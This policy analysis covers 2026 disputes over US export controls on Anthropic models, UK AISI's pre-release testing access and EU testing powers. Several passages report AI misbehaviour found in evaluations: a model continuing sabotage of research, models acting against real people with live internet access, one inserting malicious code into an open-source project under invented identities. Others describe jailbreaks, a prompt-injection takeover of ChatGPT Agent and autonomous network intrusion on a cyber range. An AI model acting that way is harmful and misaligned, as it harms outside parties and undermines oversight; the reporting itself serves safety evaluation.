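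The best defence of the order is that officials thought the risk was urgent and had few other ways to act. One peer told the House of Lords that the US government had used the legislation available to it, without any hidden agenda. Just Security points out that, without broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue private orders to individual companies. The Treasury has used sanctions law against cloud services for Russia, but the Harvard Law Review essay finds that sanctions law fits even less well, partly because Congress has barred the government from using it to restrict "informational materials".

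This defence explains why the department used export controls much better than it explains how it used them. The second letter showed that BIS could exempt organisations by name, so it could have exempted allied testers on 12 June, although Anthropic would have needed time to set up separate access for them. Anthropic did not object in principle to the government blocking dangerous models, but wanted it done through a fair and open legal process. Five senators also called for legislation in a letter published on 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), and asked what the administration would do to avoid disrupting access for users in allied countries.

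### What allied governments lost

The order made no exception for allies. Britain asked for one within days, and a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of it. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 country would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected any reversal to apply worldwide. If the aim was to take the models off the market until Anthropic fixed the safeguards, refusing an exemption makes some sense for ordinary British customers but less for AISI, which could have helped check the repair.

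AISI kept the results of its pre-launch tests and could still use Anthropic's older models. It is not publicly known whether AISI could still use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 during the 18 days of controls. Anthropic said it was removing access for all users, which seems to include government testers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also counts allied safety institutes among those affected by limits on foreign access. In the Lords, the minister said that AISI had tested both models and that Britain was in touch with Washington. She did not say whether the institute still had access, and nobody asked her directly. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic applied for a licence on AISI's behalf.

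If AISI did lose access, it could not try Amazon's technique on the running model or test the new classifier. CAISI tested the new safeguards, but Anthropic's account of the repair does not mention AISI. All the work on a safeguard that hundreds of millions of people would then rely on took place within the eighteen days. The partial return on 26 June would not have restored AISI's access, because all the organisations on the approved list were American, according to Chatham House. A British government tester therefore still needed a licence to use Mythos 5, although a British citizen working for one of those companies did not.

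Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the order ended this access days later. It is unclear whether anyone in the EU had started using the model. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as still under discussion just before the order, but also lists ENISA among the bodies the order cut off.

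A European Commission spokesperson said on 14 June that measures such as the export order should not discriminate against partners, and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). French and Dutch politicians also called for Europe to depend less on American AI. EU and American officials discussed a scheme for trusted partners, but Chandler (2026, *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*) found that the US had made no commitment as of 22 June.

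From 1 July allied testers could again use Fable 5 like any other customer, but Mythos 5 took longer. Although the department had lifted the controls on both models, Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government before restoring Mythos 5 to its international partners. ENISA received the model only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is not clear how much of the delay was due to the US government and how much to Anthropic.

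## How did Britain lose early access without an export order?

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to one of the two models that the Commerce Department had briefly controlled in June. No export order covered the new model, and AISI still had its agreement to test Anthropic's models before release but did not get to test this one. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked that American officials be allowed to test new models before AISI. The request had no legal force, but it fit a voluntary review scheme that President Trump had set up in June, in which the US government sees a powerful model before any other outsider.

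### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Section 3, the part that matters to allied testers, gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

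Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that an abandoned draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

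The 30 days come before the company gives the model to its trusted partners, which could leave an allied institute with very little time. Suppose a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 8 October. The US government could start testing on 1 September. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, it gets one week before the public launch, or no time if the company launches to partners and the public on the same day. If the company instead shares the model with both governments on 1 September, AISI gets more than five weeks.

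It is unclear whether AISI counts as a trusted partner, because the order does not mention allied governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of a trusted partner. The scheme also covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, and nothing in the order would give American testers early access to that model.

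Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. Section 3 of the order disclaims any power to create a licensing requirement for new models, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. The Commerce Department could therefore require Anthropic to obtain a licence ten days after the order without breaching it. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the US government in court, so neither a developer nor an ally could sue over how officials run the scheme.

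The framework was due by 1 August, but the administration has not published it. In a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) on 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but wanted to know the scheme's standards, structure and requirements. The administration had already declined to make the framework public, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). An allied government therefore cannot look up whether its testers qualify for early access, how long they should expect to wait, or who could hear a complaint.

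### Why would a company obey a voluntary request?

The June export order is probably the main reason. It took Anthropic's two best models off the market for 18 days, and the Commerce Department could send another letter just as quickly. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress may want to consider how the episode affects companies' compliance with the supposedly voluntary scheme.

In an August letter to the administration, five senators also asked which laws officials rely on when they tell a company to modify a model (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). They included informal instructions and cases where officials raise the prospect of an export control if the company does not comply. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened Anthropic or OpenAI over AISI. However, the senators noted that OpenAI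 limited access to GPT-5.6 in June after discussions with the administration, so the company had already changed a launch without a formal order.

Anthropic had an extra reason because it was already consulting Washington about foreign access to its most capable models. Even when the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, two months before Mythos 5.1 came out, the company was still coordinating with the government on giving its international partners access to Mythos 5.

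Companies also risk little by making AISI wait, since it loses them no important customer and they can still launch on time. Refusing the White House could hurt them far more. They may also agree that the US government should have time to fix its own systems before anyone else gets a model that is very good at breaking into them.

### The Mythos 5.1 case

Until September, AISI was one of the few organisations that got Anthropic's top models before release, according to the minister's June statement in Hansard.

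Anthropic split version 5.1 in two, as it had version 5. TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 as the broadly available version and Mythos 5.1 as the less restricted one for approved organisations. AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 after the launch, like any other customer, but it lost the chance to look for problems before the launch and to study the model with fewer safeguards.

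The Financial Times reported about a week after the launch that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI despite giving access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of its testing before release. Unnamed British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor describes a different British fear, that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

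AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged the loss of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The committee had been trying to meet AISI since July for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, and on 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete about the delay, without mentioning Mythos 5.1. De Zoete's letter, which AISI published that month, said Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as ITPro reports, so Anthropic had not singled out AISI. De Zoete added that AISI was in daily contact with companies including Anthropic, but he did not explain why Anthropic had limited access to US organisations.

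Anthropic has not explained it either. The company gave AISI no reason, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by NDTV Profit. But its launch announcement contains a strong hint. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners at home and abroad. Anthropic had said almost the same thing about Mythos 5 in June, when the government had just been deciding by name who could use that model.

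The best evidence against a general American ban at that point is that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release, the week before the Mythos 5.1 story broke. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro about the test, and de Zoete's letter confirmed it. Perhaps American officials had already finished with GPT-6 Astra, or perhaps they had asked only Anthropic to wait. Anthropic may also have been more cautious than it needed to be, given what had happened to it in June. The US government probably influenced the decision on Mythos 5.1, but nobody has shown that it made the decision.

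### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The office coordinates cyber policy from the White House and does not issue export licences, but its director is one of the officials the NSA must consult about which models Executive Order 14409 covers.

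Politico had two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. According to Stan, the official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that these were American companies and that reviewing first was "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg.

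The request very likely happened, since officials from both governments described it and neither company denied it. The reason the official gave also matches the sequence in the June order, which puts the government first and partners afterwards. The case of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with the official's claim about every new model. The White House reportedly wanted AISI to wait for the American review, and OpenAI could have shared the model after that review but before the public launch.

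It is not publicly known when the office made the request, whether it put anything in writing, or whether it mentioned consequences for refusing. It is also unclear whether the request covered Mythos 5.1 or came after its launch. Stan reports that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but there is no comparable evidence about OpenAI.

Some coverage went further than the evidence. ITPro opened its story by saying that AISI would not get to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the companies did not answer its questions, and no one has confirmed that they withheld Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna from AISI. The Indian Express points out that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. AISI told ITPro only that it continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

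### The October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could now give models to AISI before release without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions.

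Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech in London the next day that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with the US government and the AI companies to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release. He mentioned a meeting of leading developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and discussions at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Trump and Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met at the UN on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, so the British government may have been working on the problem before it became public.

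"Retain" suggests that AISI never lost its access, but NDTV Profit and LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* both describe a reversal of American policy. Narayan had an obvious reason to choose the gentler word, since he was relying on the White House's goodwill. Still, he would hardly have needed weeks of talks with Washington to keep access that was never in doubt. His speech is the closest either government has come to confirming the September request on the record.

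The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which AISI was already testing. This access was significant because Google had said it would limit the model to vetted cybersecurity experts. But the reports about the White House request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model could not show that the request had ended. Evidence that it had ended came in November.

### Britain's access in December 2026

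Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 within a month of Narayan's speech. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI and two other outside testers, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model underlying both before release. AISI had therefore regained early access to Anthropic's most capable line of models. Anthropic has two sets of safeguards for the model, and the report does not specify which of them, if any, were on when AISI tested it. It is also not publicly known how long AISI had to test the model, whether it can still use Mythos 5.2, or whether it ever received Mythos 5.1.

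AISI also works closely with OpenAI. On 1 December it published hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, both with their safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI would have needed OpenAI's help to test the models this way. The tests do not show whether AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release.

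| Model | Did AISI test it before release? | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Minister's statement to the House of Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Cabinet Office and de Zoete's letter |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | De Zoete's letter and Anthropic's announcement |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Not known | Reports of the White House request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under test in October, with access limited to vetted users | Narayan's speech |
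| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Help Net Security |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested by 1 December, but timing not known | Help Net Security |

The gap in AISI's access was short. The only confirmed loss is one model from one company, and AISI was testing that model's successor about two months later. The reversal may not help other allies, though. Reports of it mention only Britain, and NDTV Profit says The Telegraph's story is about preferential access for AISI. No other allied institute has publicly reported receiving similar permission.

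Neither government has published written terms for AISI's access. There could be a private exchange of letters, but Narayan attributed his confidence to "the conversations we've had" and did not mention a document. It is unclear whether the White House gave up its claim to review models first or just agreed to let AISI test them at the same time. When Burnham set out his plans for AI at the end of November, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street. He did not announce a right to test their models or an agreement with Washington.

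AISI still relies on the same voluntary agreements that failed to get it Mythos 5.1, and the White House could repeat its request at any time without publishing anything. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

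## What does allied testing add, and why might Washington review first?

Losing early access matters to the extent that AISI's tests find things nobody else would have found or published. The best recent example is a hacking test called Zero Energy, whose results AISI released on 1 December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI ran it on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so AISI did have early access to this model.

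### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a closed network where testers stage attacks. It simulates the computers of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the help of SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the defences.

Help Net Security describes a network in three parts, for the company's general business, system management and research. Internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and software on the machines monitored them for intruders. The model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login details. The testers told it only to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

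AISI planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for the model to find. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a small and poorly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The later Zero Energy range had no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

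| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, all 12 of its runs would have cost about $2,000, so AISI's main expense was the specialist work on the range. The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

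The test was easier than an attack on a well-run company's network would be. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking requests in the public versions. The range had automated protection but no human defenders, who might well notice an intruder at work for 15 hours. AISI also had to turn off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well with the way the range simulated its machines.

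AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and skip breaking in from outside. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test both an outside and an inside starting position in the next version. For now, the result is better evidence of what these models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post, and thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve it.

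### What Britain did with the result

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that AI progress had probably made any organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier out of date. He advised all organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if nobody could patch or monitor them. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

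Haigh also said the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a good security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledged that none of his advice was new. The test did give British organisations a reason to act on that advice sooner.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability when it launched the model, and Constantin reports that AISI's results supported this rating, so the testing did not reveal a danger that OpenAI had missed. Confirmation is still useful, because a security agency can give firmer advice when the evidence comes from a network it helped review than when it comes from a company describing its own product. In its open letter to business leaders in the spring, the UK government gave independent verification of what AI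 can do as a main reason for having AISI.

A second tester may also get a different result if it allows more computing per run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. AISI says it allowed 100 million tokens per run when it tested Mythos Preview in the spring, but its comparison included older models that had been allowed only 10 million. With a limit of 10 million, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed Zero Energy, and the testers would have reported that the model was much safer.

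AISI's access to closed models helps it forecast what open ones will soon do. In July AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It could not measure this gap if it tested only open models. Haigh used a similar estimate, four to six months, to warn that during 2027 anyone might be able to download a model as good at hacking as Astra.

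### What AISI found in Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the two models in June, describes their risks and abilities. It has separate sections on AISI's tests of hacking ability, safeguards, model behaviour, and how well a monitor can follow the model's written reasoning.

In one sabotage test, testers gave Mythos 5 a record of a task in which an AI had apparently begun to undermine the research it was working on, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 carried on with the sabotage more often than earlier models did. Anthropic replied that it did not consider this actively dangerous, because the model had not chosen the first steps and earlier models had produced similar results in tests of this kind. That is a fair point about the method, but it also meant that Anthropic was deciding how much weight to give a worrying finding about its own product.

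There is less evidence about the safeguards. According to Hansard, the peer who told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways around them also said that Anthropic released the model anyway. Anthropic says that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible, which is consistent with the peer's account. Nobody has said publicly whether Anthropic changed anything before launch because of AISI's tests. Anthropic did announce a fix, a new classifier, but only after Amazon's report and the American export order. AISI had either missed Amazon's technique or thought it too minor to delay the launch.

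AISI could not have held up the launch in any case, because it has no power to delay or stop a release. The same peer asked for a law to give it that power. The minister did not offer one, and said the government would keep supporting the regulators of individual industries.

Developers have acted on government testers' findings in other cases. OpenAI, for example, fixed weaknesses they found in GPT-5 before releasing it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the two institutes found blind spots in the company's filters, which Anthropic then improved. The institutes also built a system that automatically turned a weak jailbreak into one that worked across many forbidden tasks.

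OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an American example. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but when it combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI's instructions, about half of its attempts succeeded in taking over the session and impersonating the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI tested the released product, but it had already learned how the system worked through early access. Both companies chose which examples to publish, so they may have left out findings that they ignored.

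### Relying on one national tester

Allies would need AISI less if CAISI tested every important American model and told them what it found. But CAISI is short of money, the administration has stopped it from publishing its assessments, and three of its senior officials may be moving to the White House. If they go, CAISI will lose much of its leadership, and some of the people who assess models may end up working alongside those who decide whether to restrict them.

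The ban on publishing already limits what outsiders can check. When Fable 5 went back on sale, the public had only Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of the new safeguards. CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment. Some of CAISI's work is still published through Britain, including the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

AISI has weaknesses as a second opinion. It develops tests together with CAISI, so both could miss the same problems, and it needs the goodwill of the companies it tests. That need does not seem to have stopped it from publishing unfavorable findings so far. On 28 September, four days after Politico reported the White House request that AISI wait its turn, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with other people's software without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

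An outside opinion would also have been useful in June, when Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how dangerous Amazon's jailbreak was. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the administration had an order to defend. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, but someone without a stake in the result still has to apply the scale.

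### The case for American review first

If a company finishes a model that can take over a defended network for $168, every additional group that has the model adds to the risk until US agencies have found and fixed the weaknesses in their own systems. An administration official gave essentially this reason for the September request. A government has far too many systems to fix within hours, so a head start of up to 30 days looks modest.

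Each additional test site is also another place where a model could be stolen. Government testers often need a model with its safeguards off, which would be much more useful to a thief than the public product. The testers' findings are sensitive too, because a description of how to get past a safeguard can help criminals until the developer fixes it.

AISI provided some evidence for this worry. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) describes a hacking evaluation that AISI ran 122 times on seven models between 25 and 28 July. AISI had turned off the safeguards against hacking and given the models live internet access so they could find their own tools. In 10 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

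In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several online identities to win over its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, but by then the tests had been running for up to three days. In October AISI described the security changes it had made and said some work remained. An American official could reasonably ask why a powerful unreleased model should go to a second site before the first has finished with it.

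Washington also has a reason to review first because the developers are American companies under American law, and Congress and the public will blame Washington first if one of their models causes a disaster. The US government can force a company to act, as it showed in June, whereas AISI can only advise. It makes some sense for the government that can stop a release to get the information first. Dealing with one government at a time also makes a company less likely to face contradictory demands. Britain would probably want to review a frontier model first if a British company built it.

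Washington can review a model first and give allies access afterwards. If AISI gets the model a few weeks later, it can still run its tests, and the developer can still improve the safeguards after launch.

### Why allies object

The need for time to fix US systems is a better reason to delay a wide release than to delay AISI's access. British testers do not attack American agencies, and if they find a flaw in software that both governments use, they can tell Washington, which should speed up the repairs. The argument about time therefore depends mostly on the risk of leaks, because keeping the model from AISI makes US systems safer only if the model or AISI's findings might leak, or if Washington suspects that Britain would keep the flaws secret for its own spies.

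The July incident supports the argument about leaks, but it happened more than six weeks after Mythos 5 came out, so American review before launch would not have prevented it. Cutting off internet access would have prevented it, and AISI later did this for Zero Energy. Washington could ask every site that receives an unreleased model, in any country, to meet the same security standard. That would address the danger more directly than making one country's testers wait.

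The incident also showed why a second set of tests is worth having. Before launch, Anthropic's system card had reported that automated monitoring of staff use of Mythos 5 found no overtly malicious actions. AISI gave the model a hacking task, removed its safeguards and connected it to the internet, which is closer to what a criminal would do. AISI had never before seen a model target real people in this way. It says the behaviour surfaced in a "controlled evaluation", which overstates how controlled the test was, but developers and other testers now know to look for it.

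Allies face the same attackers as the United States. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. According to Engadget, one victim was Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and some of its online services were down for days. If US agencies get a month to prepare and allied agencies get no time, attackers may turn to the allies.

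Waiting also leaves allied defenders less time to prepare before similar abilities spread. If open-weight models catch up in four to six months, a 30-day wait takes up between about a sixth and a quarter of that time. How much this matters depends on how they would have used it. Haigh was repeating advice that many organisations had already failed to follow, and another month might not have changed their minds. The extra month could matter more to a government that had to decide which of its own systems to replace first.

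National responsibility is a good reason for Washington to make the final decision on restricting an American model, but it does not determine when AISI should start testing. If both governments tested at the same time, US officials would still get their full 30 days. Testing at the same time seems better for most models, as long as AISI's security is good enough. A short American head start is easier to defend for a model with exceptional hacking ability, especially if officials say in advance how long it will last.

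### Which harms from 2026 are documented?

The clearest loss is that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, though eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review could still find problems. Nobody has publicly identified a flaw in Mythos 5.1 that AISI would have caught, or an attack that exploited one.

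If the June export order did cut AISI off from Mythos 5, AISI had the model again by 25 July, when it began the evaluation that went wrong. No one has reported any specific work that AISI had to cancel in those six weeks. Europe's cybersecurity agency had a longer documented delay, waiting until September for Mythos 5.

There is no public evidence that the September request delayed a warning to British defenders. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release around the start of September but did not publish the model's Zero Energy results until December. AISI may have briefed the NCSC privately much earlier, but its own timetable seems to have delayed the public warning more than anything Washington did.

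Harm of this kind is hard to see because nobody knows which flaws a skipped test would have found. If AISI now has Mythos 5.1, it could measure some of the harm by testing the launch version and recording what it would have told Anthropic in August. AISI has not published such a test.

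## Does a legal right to test secure access?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has been able to order an AI company to give official testers access to a model, and to fine it for refusing. Britain has no such power and relies on voluntary agreements. Yet neither Britain's AISI nor the EU got access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it in September, and AISI had tested the earlier Mythos models months before any EU body did.

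### What the EU can demand

The EU's power comes from the AI Act, its main law on AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Companies have had to follow those rules since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since August 2026. A 2026 package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, does not seem to have changed that date or the articles on testing. Models on the EU market before August 2025 are exempt until August 2027, but all the American models in dispute in 2026 are newer.

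*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical records that companies must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to check that they are complying.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model if the documents do not settle whether the company is complying. It can also test one to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert.

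The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the EU, on paper, deeper access than AISI is publicly known to have. The Commission can ask for ordinary use of a model, or for access to its source code, its weights or the computers it runs on, up to the level the company's own employees have. The company may not impose limits that would seriously hamper the tests. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the testers did, which would help if their questions drew on secret information.

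The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or funding with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. This could count against specialist testing firms that developers hire. The company can object to an expert but has no veto.

A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn.

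The EU does not appear to have ordered access to any model yet. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of which covered independent outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had sent only information requests so far.

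The Commission says it prefers to start with informal talks, and it may also have too few staff to run many full evaluations. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the AI Office's total staff at about 125, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

### Can the EU test a model before release?

Early access to models is the most useful thing AISI gets from its voluntary agreements, and the EU's legal right is weakest there. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions".

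The Commission reads its powers fairly broadly. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that companies must manage a model's risks from the start of its main training run until they retire it. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would apply the rules during testing only if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official's example was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two statements are compatible if companies have duties during development but the AI Office normally waits until a model's launch to intervene.

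Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to the development phase.

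The one tool the Commission could use before a launch is an emergency power to keep a model off the EU market temporarily, but it first needs initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. A company that wants to sell in Europe might give testers early access to avoid this. AISI often gets models weeks before release, but the AI Office probably could not count on the same.

Models that companies share only with chosen partners raise a similar problem. When Mythos 5.1 launched, no organisation outside the United States had it, so Anthropic could argue that it had never put the model on the EU market. However, Fable 5 is on general sale and has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the AI Office may be able to demand employee-level access to that model and test it with the safeguards off. There is no sign that the office has tried.

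### The EU's negotiations for Mythos

The EU negotiated an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the Commission's enforcement powers had begun. When Anthropic introduced the model in April, it gave access to about 40 organisations, but none in the EU, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*. After weeks of talks, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May, and Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

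The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. An ENISA spokesperson said the terms were still under discussion, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. One open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while ENISA used the model. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the early-June result as an agreement, but a later Bloomberg report, published in Business Standard as *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. So when the American export order arrived on 12 June, the EU probably lost an offer of access rather than a model ENISA was already testing.

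On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 nine days before the announcement, but a Commission spokesperson said ENISA would not get it. Nobody has said publicly whether ENISA has since received that model or its successor, Mythos 5.2.

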